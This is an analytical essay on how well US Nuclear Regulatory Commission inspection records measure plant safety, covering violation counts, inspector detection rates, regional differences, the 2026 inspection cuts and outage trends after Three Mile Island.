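GAO's *Efforts to Ensure Nuclear Power Plant Safety Can Be Strengthened* (1987) counted 12,170 violations found in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, or about 2,000 a year. NRC headquarters did not routinely combine its regional offices' information on what utilities had done about these violations, so it had no national picture of how many the plants had corrected.

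GAO also looked at five plants that had long records of violations but that the NRC had not ordered to close. At all but one, either a safety incident made it impossible to keep running the plant, or the utility shut it down once the problems had become severe. This is consistent with the idea that violations predict more serious problems. But without a comparison group, we don't know how many plants with equally bad records kept running without serious trouble, so we can't tell how often the prediction is correct.

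The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, compiled a longer series from the NRC's computer files. *Inspections, Violations, and Penalties* (Long, Maurer and Burnham, 1992) covers close to 50,000 inspections of 130 plants from 1975 to August 1989. Inspectors found about 27,000 violations, and the NRC proposed 629 fines. Plants averaged 14 violations a year, about one of them serious.

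For plants in commercial operation, violations fell while inspection rose:

| Per operating plant | 1976 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection time, in 40-hour weeks | 21 | 75 |
| Violations found | 23 | 13 |
| Inspection hours per violation found | about 37 | about 231 |

These figures could be good evidence of improvement. If inspectors noticed and recorded at least as large a share of breaches in 1988 as in 1976, breaches must have fallen by at least 43% for the count to drop from 23 to 13. Inspectors' time at each plant had more than tripled, so they probably didn't notice a smaller share.

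The weak point is that an inspector can notice a breach and not record it, which has the same effect on the records as missing it. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a hostile report by an advocacy group, cites a 1993 report by the NRC's Inspector General in which inspectors said that others had dissuaded them from finding violations. This account is second-hand and doesn't show how common the practice was. But if inspectors became less willing to record small breaches between 1976 and 1988, the 43% figure no longer holds. Long and colleagues likewise cautioned that violation rates depend on the behaviour of inspectors as well as utilities.

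Even if the improvement was real, inspections may not have caused it. The NRC also became more willing to punish violations. Before 1980 it proposed about seven fines a year against operating plants. It proposed 37 in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the number kept rising. Fines rose from under 2% of violations before 1980 to about 8% from 1987. Plants may have become more careful because of the fines, the inspections, or fear across the industry after the accident, and national totals can't separate these explanations.

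Comparisons between plants are also inconclusive. Long and colleagues found almost no relation between how much time the NRC spent at a reactor and how often it found serious violations there, with serious violation rates accounting for less than 1% of the variation in inspection time. Overall violation rates accounted for only 15%. They took this as a sign that the NRC was not concentrating on problem plants. It is also possible that the NRC did send more inspectors to bad plants and that the extra inspection reduced their violations, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

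Researchers already knew about this problem. Harrington and Kopp planned a model of nuclear regulation that would determine compliance, inspection frequency and penalties together, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. Feinstein focused on a different problem, which is that inspectors miss things.

### From national totals to single inspections

Feinstein analysed more than a thousand inspections of commercial reactors, with the individual inspection as his unit of analysis. He modelled the rate at which violations occurred during each inspection period, using both a yes-or-no model and a Poisson count model. He then extended the models to allow for violations that inspectors miss and for violations that persist from one inspection to the next.

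The yes-or-no version treats an inspection that found one violation the same as one that found nine. How much information this loses depends on how violations bunch together, which the TRAC figures show roughly. In 1988 an operating plant had about 30 inspections and 13 violations, or 0.43 violations per inspection. If violations had followed a single Poisson distribution, about 35% of inspections would have found at least one. Only 29% did, and these found an average of 1.5 each. Violations were therefore somewhat bunched, but an inspection that found any typically found only one or two.

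Counts also have a drawback, because they depend on how each inspector records violations. If a plant uses a bad procedure on four pumps, one inspector may record one violation and another may record four. The second inspector would appear to have found four times as much in a count model, but not in the yes-or-no version. Agreement between the two versions would therefore be some reassurance that differences in recording habits were not driving the results.

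Allowing for persistence makes sense for faults that nobody has a reason to fix, but it is harder when successive inspections cover different subjects. An inspector who checks emergency planning in May is unlikely to notice a radiation protection fault that a colleague missed in April. A researcher who treated the May visit as a second chance to find that fault would wrongly take its absence from the record as a sign that it had gone away or never existed.

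Feinstein used the models to study which factors are associated with noncompliance, how plants rank by how likely they are to commit violations, how much detection rates vary among inspectors, and how undetected violations relate to abnormal occurrences.

### Which plants are worst?

Comparing the number of violations found can give the wrong direction for an effect. Suppose an old plant commits 12 breaches in a period and a new plant commits 10, but inspectors notice only 30% of breaches at the old plant, compared with 50% at the new one, because the old plant keeps messier records. Inspectors would find an average of 3.6 violations at the old plant and 5 at the new one, so the old plant would appear to have 28% fewer breaches when it actually had 20% more.

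A researcher who uses separate equations for breaches and detection can in principle divide the effect of age between them, if other variables affect only one of the two processes. The result is still an association. If old plants commit more breaches, the cause may be their age, or it may be that the companies that built the first plants manage them differently.

Rankings have the same problem. In the TRAC data, some utilities had four or five times as many violations per plant as others. Florida Power Corporation's Crystal River 3 reactor was among the worst, with an average of 33 a year. But inspectors in the southeastern region found an average of 22 violations per plant each year, compared with 13 in the western region. Some of Crystal River's bad record may be due to its southeastern inspectors.

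Correcting for detection could change a ranking, as in this invented example. A relative detection rate of 1 is average, so plant A's rate of 1.5 means that inspectors there are 1.5 times as likely as average to notice a breach.

| | Violations found | Relative detection rate | Adjusted for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 12 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Plant B | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Plant C | 9 | 0.75 | 12 |

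Plant A ranks worst by raw count and best after the adjustment. The order depends only on relative detection rates, so ranking plants is one of the better uses of Feinstein's method.

But a ranking can also be mostly noise. If the counts are Poisson, the gap of 3 between plants A and C has a standard error of about 4.6. A gap of that proportion would reach two standard errors only with more than nine times as many inspections, and uncertainty in the detection rates would push that number higher. A study of about a thousand inspections might separate the best plants from the worst, but it is unlikely to rank those in the middle reliably.

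### Inspectors who notice more, or write down more

Some of the variation between inspectors is luck. Suppose 50 equally good inspectors each make 20 visits and find violations at the TRAC average of 0.54 per inspection. Each would find about 11 on average, but the luckiest could easily find four times as many as the unluckiest. A researcher has to subtract this variation before concluding that inspectors differ.

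The subject of an inspection also affects how many breaches an inspector finds. Going by the figures from Lynch and colleagues, an inspector who specialised in environmental protection would find nearly three times as many breaches per hour as an equally observant one who specialised in pipe supports. A researcher can use the detection equation to compare the two fairly only if it accounts for what they were inspecting.

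The remaining differences between inspectors reflect both what they notice and what they choose to record. Long and colleagues found that in 1988 inspectors in the west-central region recorded violations in 48% of their inspections, compared with 29% nationally. Over the 1980s, about 4% of that region's violations were serious, compared with 10% in the western region. One NRC official called the west-central inspectors "nit pickers". A detection model would assign them high detection rates, although they may have been no better than other inspectors at noticing a serious fault. The NRC would want to train inspectors who overlook breaches, but write clearer rules for those who disagree about what to record.

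If two groups inspect the same plants independently, each group's detection rate can be estimated as the share of the other group's findings that it also made. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* describes a comparison close to this by Public Citizen, a group opposed to nuclear power. Public Citizen compared the NRC's public reports with confidential ones by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. The NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings that the institute had identified.

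The comparison is better evidence of how much a public inspection record can omit than of how much inspectors miss. NRC inspectors had access to the institute's findings, so they may have known about many of the shortcomings and left them out of the record. Some, such as unrealistic emergency exercises, may not have broken any NRC requirement. The comparison therefore does not show that the NRC's detection rate was below 50%.

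### Do missed violations lead to abnormal occurrences?

The last part of Feinstein's study comes closest to addressing safety. If plants with more undetected violations also have more abnormal occurrences, inspectors might be able to prevent some of these occurrences by finding more violations.

How much a correlation between violations and abnormal occurrences would mean depends on which events count as abnormal occurrences. The NRC uses the term as a formal category in its reports to Congress and applies it rarely. For April to June 1989, it listed one at the country's operating plants, for significant deficiencies in management controls at the Surry plant. That was a judgement about how people were running the plant, not a sudden event like a pipe break. An occurrence of this kind is so similar to a violation that a correlation between the two would hardly be surprising.

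The number of undetected violations in this comparison is an estimate, because nobody has a list of them. A basic count model calculates the expected number by multiplying the breach rate by the share of breaches that inspectors miss, and it estimates both from the characteristics of the plant and the inspection. If old plants commit more breaches, and also have more abnormal occurrences because their equipment is worn, the model will estimate more undetected violations at old plants. That estimate will correlate with abnormal occurrences even if no undetected violation ever caused one.

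Weak management could have the same effect. Suppose a badly managed plant has 20 undetected violations and two abnormal occurrences a year, and a well managed one has five and 0.5. Both plants have one occurrence for every ten undetected violations, which could be because the violations cause the occurrences or because bad management causes both. If the violations are the cause, finding and fixing half of the 20 would prevent one occurrence a year. If management is the cause, it might prevent none.

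The reporting of events could also produce the correlation. If inspectors look harder after an abnormal occurrence is reported, they will find violations that were already there, and the plant's estimated breach rate will go up. Poor record-keeping, however, might hide both violations and events, which would weaken the correlation.

A better test would compare the same plant after visits by more and less observant inspectors. Less observant inspectors miss more violations, so if violations cause abnormal occurrences, more occurrences should follow their visits. This comparison would control for the plant's age and management, which don't change from one visit to the next. It would still be valid only if the NRC assigned inspectors without regard to the plant's current condition.

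The test needs far more data than anyone is likely to have. Suppose a plant has 10 breaches, one inspector misses four and another misses six, and each missed breach has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an occurrence before the next visit. After 500 visits by each inspector, we would expect two occurrences following the first inspector's visits and three following the second's. We would need nearly 20,000 visits by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With about a thousand inspections, a researcher would have to rely mainly on differences between plants, where age and management are hardest to rule out as explanations.

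A positive correlation between undetected violations and abnormal occurrences would still be some evidence that such violations often cause them. We would expect a correlation if they did, so its absence would be a reason for doubt. But to conclude that more inspection would prevent events, we would also have to know that the extra hours would find the violations that lead to events, and that plants would fix the causes of those violations. We cannot establish either from Feinstein's inspection data alone.

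### Plants that stay good or bad

There is some independent evidence that plants differ in lasting ways. In *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft study for the NRC, Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992) used public data on plants and the utilities that owned them, mostly from 1985 and 1986, to predict several indicators of plant performance in 1987 and 1988. These included scrams, safety system failures, significant events and workers' exposure to radiation.

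Past performance was the most consistent predictor of most of the indicators, but the other useful predictors varied by indicator. For example, Nichols and colleagues plotted predicted safety system failures against the number of major violations in 1985, but for scrams they used the plant's costs, experience and earlier scrams.

A plant might have many violations year after year because the same strict inspectors keep visiting it, but their strictness can't explain repeated scrams. Those must come from something lasting about the plant itself, such as its equipment or management. The scram result therefore makes it more plausible that a lasting weakness could produce both undetected violations and abnormal occurrences.

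Undetected violations could still help keep a weak plant weak, if faults build up and eventually cause trouble. Past performance would predict later performance whether or not they do. A researcher could learn a little more by checking whether estimated undetected violations still predict abnormal occurrences among plants with similar past records. If they did, a lasting difference between plants would be a less convincing explanation, though a recent change in management could still cause both the violations and the occurrences.

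The differences between these plants persisted even though the NRC was already inspecting them for dozens of weeks a year. With less inspection, the gap might have been much wider or about the same. Nichols and colleagues warned against using their results to predict when a particular plant would run into trouble, because individual plants were unlikely to follow the pattern of the whole population.

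## Why counts of NRC findings vary between regions and over time

Feinstein studied differences among individual inspectors in the 1980s, under older NRC rules. Since 2000, inspectors have followed the same baseline procedures at every plant and graded their findings on a common scale. If loose rules caused the earlier differences, the new system should have reduced them. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared the NRC's four regional offices over the system's first 13 years and found that one had recorded 2.7 times as many low-level findings per reactor as another.

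### Four regions, one set of procedures

GAO used NRC data from 2000 to 2012 on all 65 plants then operating, excluding security data. It classified green findings and the least serious violations as "nonescalated", and everything more serious as "escalated". About 2% of the roughly 12,000 findings were escalated.

| | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
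| Nonescalated findings | 2,518 | 1,885 | 3,148 | 3,225 |
| Nonescalated, per reactor | 97 | 57 | 131 | 154 |
| Nonescalated, per 1,000 inspection hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Escalated findings | 54 | 64 | 93 | 46 |
| Escalated, per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

The West had the most nonescalated findings despite having the fewest reactors, and the Southeast had the fewest findings despite having the most reactors. Part of the gap may arise because Southeastern plants have more reactors each, and a fault in a programme that two reactors share may produce only one finding. The West still recorded 2.2 times as many findings per plant as the Southeast.

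GAO also reported that findings per inspection hour per reactor differed by a factor of more than 3.5, but that figure adjusts for size twice, because dividing by hours already accounts for the number of reactors. The hourly rates in the table differ by a factor of 2.3.

Three explanations that NRC officials offered GAO fit the regional data poorly. Officials said that more hours of inspection lead to more findings, but inspectors spent only 17% more hours per reactor in the West than in the Southeast. They spent more in the Northeast than in either region, yet recorded 37% fewer findings per reactor there than in the West. Officials also said that plants in trouble get more scrutiny, but reactors in the West and Southeast had spent almost the same time under increased oversight, about 11 of the 48 quarters from 2001 to 2012. Finally, officials suggested that older reactors have more findings,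 but the West's reactors were the youngest, at 28 years on average compared with 33 in the Southeast.

The remaining explanation that GAO could test was fleet ownership. A company that owns several plants often responds to a finding at one by making the same improvement at all of them, so regions with more fleet reactors should have fewer findings. The Southeast, where 94% of reactors belonged to fleets, had the fewest findings, and the West, where 24% did, had the most. But the Midwest had both more fleet reactors and more findings than the Northeast. A random ordering of four regions would put the right ones at the top and bottom one time in 12, so with four explanations to try, one match is weak evidence.

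Resident inspectors at one plant with many findings blamed the number on managers who had put off maintenance for years to save money. GAO had no data to check whether maintenance differed between regions.

### Different plants or different inspectors?

If western plants had more wrong with them, we would expect more serious findings there as well as more small ones. If western inspectors were stricter, we would expect the gap between regions to be widest for small problems, where inspectors have more discretion. They and their regional colleagues decide whether a deficiency is more than minor, and they can record related problems as one finding or several. Escalated findings get much more review, including from NRC headquarters.

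The figures better fit the explanation that inspectors in the West were stricter. If the West had received escalated findings at 2.7 times the Southeast's rate, it would have had about 110, but it had 46. If these counts follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two regions' escalated rates is about 0.8 to 1.65, well below 2.7.

Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, also told GAO that the western office pursued low-level findings more aggressively than the others. An internal NRC review in 2006 had found that each region followed the guidance but had its own culture, and that the regions differed most in deciding which problems were more than minor.

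Two things complicate this explanation. First, GAO described escalated findings as largely consistent across regions, but the Midwest had twice the Southeast's rate because it had more than three times as many violations of one grade. Either Midwestern plants were worse in that respect, or headquarters review does not remove all the differences between offices. Second, western plants may have had more faults of every kind, and strict inspectors may have caught the small ones before they became serious. Escalated counts would then be similar across regions even though the plants differed.

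Older figures make it less likely that a permanent difference between the plants explains the regional gap. In the data that Long and colleagues compiled for 1975 to 1989, the southeastern region had 22 violations per plant per year and the western region had 13. After 2000 the order was reversed, and the Southeast had the lower count. The comparison is loose because in the earlier period the NRC had a separate west-central region and many plants were new.

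The best test would be to send inspectors from one region to plants in another. The NRC started a similar pilot in 2009, in which inspectors from different regions joined the same team inspections. By 2013 the initiative that included the pilot had produced no formal report, and officials said it had covered too few activities to support conclusions about the whole agency.

These differences can affect how the NRC treats a plant. Inspectors label many findings with an underlying cause, such as human error. In general, four findings with the same cause in a year could lead the NRC to open what it calls a substantive cross-cutting issue, which meant more work for the plant and more oversight. Western plants averaged about 12 labelled findings a year and southeastern plants 4.5, so a western plant could reach four with the same cause much more easily. From 2001 to 2012, 86% of western plants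 had at least one such issue, compared with 39% in the Southeast.

GAO recommended that the NRC comprehensively analyse the causes of the regional differences. The NRC agreed to revisit its existing efforts on consistency, but thought its controls were already adequate and objected that GAO's draft made its inspections sound too subjective. The gap persisted after the recommendation. In 2022 to 2024, western plants had more than twice as many green findings per plant as southeastern ones, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Terrible Thirteen*, which is close to the ratio of 2.2 in GAO's data.

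### Fewer findings than there used to be

The same article allows a rough comparison with earlier years. It lists the 13 plants with the highest weighted number of findings from 2022 to 2024, counting each white finding as five green ones. These plants averaged under 12 green findings a year. In GAO's data, the average for all plants from 2000 to 2012 was almost 13 nonescalated findings a year. The plants with the worst recent records therefore had slightly fewer low-level findings than the average plant in the earlier period.

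The Union of Concerned Scientists included security findings, which GAO left out, but only GAO included the lowest grade of violation. The fall still looks too large for these differences to explain, unless those violations made up a big part of GAO's total.

More serious findings have probably become less common, but the size of the fall depends on what one counts. GAO's earlier audit implies roughly 120 findings above green from 2001 to 2005. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, counted only 28 white findings from January 2020 to early 2026. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' table has 31 findings above green in three years at the 13 plants it covers. Security findings may account for much of the difference, since the NRC does not publish their exact colour above green, and some findings apply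 to both reactors at a plant.

The NRC recorded 64 security findings in 2025, 48% fewer than in 2024, and the fall has several possible explanations. The NRC attributed it partly to large reductions in findings on cybersecurity, access control and equipment, but this mostly describes the fall in more detail. It also mentioned its shift towards inspections focused on risk and performance. Inspectors also completed fewer security inspections because a government shutdown had stopped them for a time.

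The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) reports that cybersecurity inspections joined the baseline programme in 2022 and that the first two rounds found hundreds of deficiencies. Since July 2025, inspectors have done only the minimum that the cybersecurity procedure requires. The 48% fall could reflect better security, inspectors having worked through a backlog of existing deficiencies, less inspection, or all of these.

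Inspector staffing has varied too. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Releases 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Results* (2024) reports that permanent resident inspectors filled 92% of posts in 2023, below the NRC's target of 95%. In the West the figure fell from 96% to 85% in a year, so a fall in findings there around that time would be weak evidence that the plants had improved.

The NRC's summary grades have also changed. Nuclear News' *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025) reports that 85 of 94 reactors were in the top performance category for 2024, and Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports 90 of 95 for 2025. But the NRC (2026) rated itself red on completing its baseline inspections in 2025, again because of the shutdown, though it did not regard this as a sign of declining performance. That may be fair to the inspectors, but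 the incomplete inspections make the 2025 grades a weaker basis for judging the plants.

### The pandemic and a leak at Diablo Canyon

Inspectors spent much less time at the plants during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 19 March 2020 the NRC told resident inspectors to visit their plants once every three working days. It encouraged them to do as much of each inspection as possible remotely.

In April, under these rules, inspectors at the Diablo Canyon plant in California reported a complete walkdown of the auxiliary feedwater system. This system supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply is not in use, so they can carry heat away from the reactor. On 23 July, plant staff found a leak of 3.9 gallons a minute in one of the system's pipes, where water trapped under the insulation had corroded through the metal.

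The NRC's Inspector General, an independent watchdog inside the agency, concluded that inspectors on the April inspection had failed to notice rain-soaked, long-degraded insulation, had not entered the area where the pipe later leaked despite reporting a complete walkdown, and had spent only about five hours directly inspecting the system at two reactors. NRC's *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry* quotes these criticisms and gives the staff's reply.

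The staff confirmed from access logs that nobody had entered that area during the April inspection, but pointed out that inspectors had been there on routine tours in January, February, March, June and July. The staff counted 9.5 hours of inspection by including work such as reviewing drawings and records. The estimate for this type of inspection was 12 hours. They also argued that inspectors are not allowed to remove insulation, and that superficial damage to its metal cover usually doesn't mean the pipe underneath has corroded. They found no evidence that inspectors should reasonably have discovered the corrosion before the pipe leaked.

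Inspectors walked past the insulation on tours in January and February, before the pandemic restrictions, without raising a concern. If it had been in bad condition for a long time by then, the tours are a good reason not to blame the pandemic for the missed problem. They also suggest that more visits of the same kind would not have helped. Inspectors had no specific training in corrosion under insulation, and the staff recommended providing it. The staff also agreed to review how much of a system an inspector must see in person to complete a walkdown.

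The best-known missed problem was at Davis-Besse. *Nuclear Inspections* (Lochbaum, 2014) describes how the plant's owner explained away rust streaming down the reactor vessel's lid in 2000, two years before workers found a hole in the lid.

The Diablo Canyon case also shows that inspection effort is hard to measure. The April inspection could be counted as one completed sample, 9.5 hours of work, five hours near the equipment, or no visits to the place that leaked. A study that used completed samples would treat it as a full inspection. The NRC later recorded one green finding because the plant had not followed its own procedure for learning from problems elsewhere. The Inspector General called this a violation, but the staff replied that the plant had not broken any NRC requirement, so a count of violations would omit the leak.

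In principle, the pandemic could help researchers estimate the effect of inspection, because the NRC reduced visits for reasons unrelated to any plant's condition. But the pandemic also disrupted the plants' own work, so even outcomes such as scrams could have changed without any effect from reduced inspection.

### From self-assessment to a smaller baseline

The pandemic restrictions were temporary, but proposals to reduce inspections permanently had begun earlier. In October 2017, industry representatives proposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with self-assessments by the plants. In the NRC's inspections, specialists look for latent conditions, which are faults that do no visible harm until the equipment is needed in an emergency.

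The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017) opposed the plan. It argued mainly that plant workers often sincerely believe a faulty arrangement is acceptable because they are used to it. A worker choosing what to review might also avoid equipment already due for repair, since each finding means more paperwork.

One of its examples was the Indian Point plant in New York, where a leak grew from an eighth of a gallon to eight gallons a minute. The operator dismissed the increase as insignificant and later relied on a pump to keep the room from flooding. NRC inspectors noticed that the pump would have no power in an accident.

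These cases are a one-sided sample because they came from NRC inspection reports, which are unlikely to include problems that plants found themselves and the NRC would have missed. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepted a more modest proposal from an NRC working group to cover the same areas with 8 to 15% less effort.

In July 2019, NRC staff proposed changing the sample sizes and hours for several baseline procedures. Power Technology reported that House Democratic leaders feared that cutting corners could lead to a disaster, while the Nuclear Energy Institute welcomed the review and attributed the industry's good performance to its safety culture and a strong, independent regulator.

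Larger changes followed the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to look for ways to make its inspections more efficient. Gavrilas (2025) set out a first round of proposals in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, and the Commission acted on them in a vote recorded on 27 January 2026 (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2026). The staff had already reduced inspection on their own authority in 2025, when they told inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the higher "nominal" number, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

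The second round was the 38% cut in baseline hours that the Commission approved in March 2026. The NRC is keeping at least two resident inspectors at each site. Some of the other changes are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity inspections per year, all plants | 27 | 19 |
| Comprehensive engineering inspection team | 7 people | 6 people |
| Team inspecting how plants find and fix problems | 4 people, four areas | 2 people, one area |

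The first two figures come from the Inspector General's audit and the NRC staff's paper. The last comes from Obadina and Siwy's slides, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. The Commission kept the PI&R inspection, held once every three years, which matters because the NRC is giving plants more credit for finding their own problems. With 19 cybersecurity inspections instead of 27, inspectors would record 30% fewer cybersecurity findings a year even if they found as many on each visit.

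Dividing the number of findings by inspection hours can correct for differences in inspection time only if the hours are recorded correctly. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that staff did not always accurately report the time they spent on cybersecurity inspections.

The NRC also approved a new test for deciding whether a problem is more than minor, the point on which the regions had differed most. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports that the staff wanted the test to be less subjective and more closely tied to actual effects on safety. The new test could narrow the gap between regions and change the national count.

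### Who found the problem?

The NRC sorts findings by how they came to light. Inspectors identify some, plant staff identify others, and some are "self-revealed", meaning that the problem became obvious on its own, for example when a pipe burst. The NRC leaves green findings out of its assessment of a plant if the plant's staff identified them. Since the January 2026 decision, white findings identified by staff no longer count towards the plant's place in the action matrix either, though the NRC still does a follow-up inspection.

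In May 2026 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to change how it distinguishes licensee-identified problems from self-revealed ones. Under the definition in force since 18 May, a problem is licensee-identified if plant staff found it through deliberate observation or a questioning attitude and entered it in the plant's system for correcting faults. A problem is self-revealed if it became apparent through easily detected degradation and fits neither of the other categories. The NRC's examples include alarms from the dosimeters workers wear to measure radiation.

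Riti argues that plants should get credit for problems revealed by an early-warning alarm, because the discovery results from the plant choosing the device, setting the level at which it sounds and training workers to respond, rather than from luck. The proposal would treat a problem as licensee-identified if such an alarm caught it before the plant exceeded a required limit. Plants would also get credit for problems found in a self-assessment just before an announced NRC inspection, provided they recorded them before the NRC found them.

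An invented example shows how much this could change the count. A plant has 20 problems in a year. Its staff find six through their own checks, NRC inspectors find eight, and six become apparent without a check or inspection, three of them through early-warning alarms. In the last column, the NRC also raises the threshold for a finding, so six of the 20 problems become too minor to count.

| | Current definition | Early alarms credited to plant | Higher threshold as well |
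|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-identified | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Self-revealed | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Counted in the assessment** | **14** | **11** | **8** |
| Licensee-identified | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Too minor to be findings | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The count falls from 14 to 8, or 43%, although the plant has the same 20 problems and the same people notice them. Reclassifying a single white finding could change a plant's grade, because one white finding moves a reactor out of the best column. Riti reviewed the 28 white findings since January 2020 and estimated that about six, or 21%, might have qualified as licensee-identified under the proposed definition.

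One reasonable argument for the change is that a plant has less reason to install sensitive alarms if it gets a worse grade for a problem that its own alarm caught early. The credit for self-assessments could also help, because a plant that searches for faults before an inspector arrives may fix some that the inspector would have missed. The inspector would then find less because the upcoming inspection had already prompted repairs. But a plant could also concentrate on the announced subject of the inspection and neglect the rest. Riti acknowledges that the new definitions could mask poor performance, but considers the risk minimal because they apply to problems of low significance and the NRC will still follow up white findings.

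The NRC has changed its definitions before. According to Riti, it widened the self-revealed category in stages from about 2005, which gave plants less credit for their own monitoring. Any comparison between the early 2000s and today therefore spans several definitions. The NRC could make later comparisons easier by classifying a sample of findings under both the old and new rules, as Riti did for white findings.

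### The case for and against fewer inspections

The NRC defended the 38% cut by citing "long-term, clear evidence" that plants had improved since 2000. It also identified areas where inspectors spent many hours but produced few findings or safety benefits, and said that plants had strong programmes for emergency preparedness, radiation protection and security. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* praised the staff's analysis of past findings as a strong foundation for the changes.

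The staff's evidence of improvement came from scrams, performance indicators and accident precursors as well as findings. Those other measures depend less on how strictly an inspector writes up problems. Plant managers told GAO that low-level findings could tie up limited resources on problems that hardly affect risk.

The argument for cutting inspection hours in areas with few findings is weaker. As with the hours-per-breach figures from the 1970s, a low count may mean that plants have few problems or that inspectors miss them. Plants may also do well in emergency preparedness only because they expect an inspection, in which case cutting hours would worsen their performance.

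The Union of Concerned Scientists' main arguments for keeping inspections are that small problems add up and that oversight deters owners from cutting corners. The Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi had 27 green findings in 2024 and the Clinton plant had two, yet both were in the best column, because the NRC does not add green findings together. The NRC says it cannot estimate their combined risk because each one may add almost none.

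Some green findings sound serious. At the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, workers wired two portable emergency generators incorrectly, and nobody noticed for eight months. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, wiring that workers had installed too close to a live conductor in 2017 caused a scram in 2023. Both faults went unnoticed under the old, larger inspection programme, so they are better evidence that small faults matter than that its extra hours catch them.

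The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests testing whether a plant's total number of green findings predicts more serious trouble. In GAO's regional figures, western plants had by far the most low-level findings per reactor but no unusual number of escalated ones. A fair test would therefore compare plants under the same regional office, where inspectors are more likely to apply the same standard.

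The effect of the cut itself would be easier to measure if the NRC had introduced it at half the plants, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Even then, researchers would have to compare something other than the number of findings.

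## Unplanned outages after the Three Mile Island accident

The record of unplanned outages does not depend on what inspectors choose to write down. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC inspected plants much more, and over the next decade the risk of an unplanned outage at older American plants fell by about half. But the NRC, the plants' owners and the states that regulate electricity prices changed many other things at about the same time, which makes the fall weaker evidence that inspection works.

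### What changed after 1979

President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that the NRC and the industry had focused on equipment and neglected the people who operate it, as Rust and Rothwell recount in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (1995). Within a year the NRC had an action plan for better operator training, redesigned control rooms, surprise inspections and more detailed reports of abnormal events. Long and colleagues found that inspection time per operating plant more than tripled between 1976 and 1988. Fines rose from about one for every ten plants in 1979 to one for every plant by 1989. In the late 1980s the NRC also kept several plants shut for years because it considered them unsafe.

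In response to the accident, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to monitor themselves. Every utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. INPO evaluates plants on site, accredits their training and helps them fix recurring faults. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). The industry's training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, and the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 to 71 by 1988, while the number of operating plants grew by only 66%.

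Some of these efforts overlapped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes how the NRC and the industry worked in parallel to spread lessons from faults at one plant to the others.

Utilities' financial incentives also changed. State commissions, which set electricity prices, had usually let utilities pass their costs on to customers. During the 1980s they refused to let utilities pass on about $14 billion of nuclear costs, compared with $0.7 billion for other power plants. By 1992 they had also introduced more than 20 incentive programmes for nuclear plants, most of them aimed at plants that produced too little electricity.

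### Why unplanned outages might measure safety

Every reactor shuts down for refuelling and maintenance, usually gradually and while everything is working. An unplanned outage nearly always starts when something goes wrong, such as a pump failing or an operator making a mistake. In the data that David and colleagues used, more than 70% of unplanned outages began with a scram, which is hard to hide.

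Scrams protect the reactor, but David and colleagues give several reasons to want fewer of them. A sudden stop from high power strains equipment and can cause a further failure. Each scram also relies on a protection system that has some chance of failing. And operators who see scrams often may become less careful about following emergency procedures.

The authors point out a weakness in this measure. In 1976–79, the plant with the lowest estimated risk of an unplanned outage was Three Mile Island 1, the twin of the reactor that melted. Its cooling system had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident, but the flaw had not caused frequent outages. A low outage rate is therefore poor evidence that a particular plant is safe, though a large fall across dozens of plants probably means that fewer things were going wrong.

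### How the Cox model works

David and colleagues studied operating spells, the periods between one outage and the next. They used 5,349 spells that began between 1976 and 1991 at the 47 American plants above 200 megawatts that had entered commercial operation before 1976. Because they used the same plants throughout, the improvement could not have come from newer plants with perhaps better designs.

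They wanted to estimate the hazard, which is the rate at which unplanned outages occur among plants that have run without one up to that point. The hazard changes during a spell. It tends to be high in the first days after a restart, then falls, and rises again in long spells. The Cox proportional hazards model allows for this without requiring the researcher to choose a curve. For a spell $i$ at plant $k$ in period $j$, the hazard after $t$ days is

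$$h(t)=\lambda_0(t)\,\exp(\alpha_{kj}+x_i'\beta)$$

Here $\lambda_0(t)$ is a baseline hazard that varies with the length of the spell and is the same for every plant. The term $\alpha_{kj}$ raises or lowers it for a particular plant in a particular period, and $x_i$ describes the individual spell. The periods are 1976–79, 1980–85 and 1986–91. If $\alpha$ falls by 0.69 from one period to the next, the hazard halves at every point in the spell, because $e^{-0.69}$ is about 0.5.

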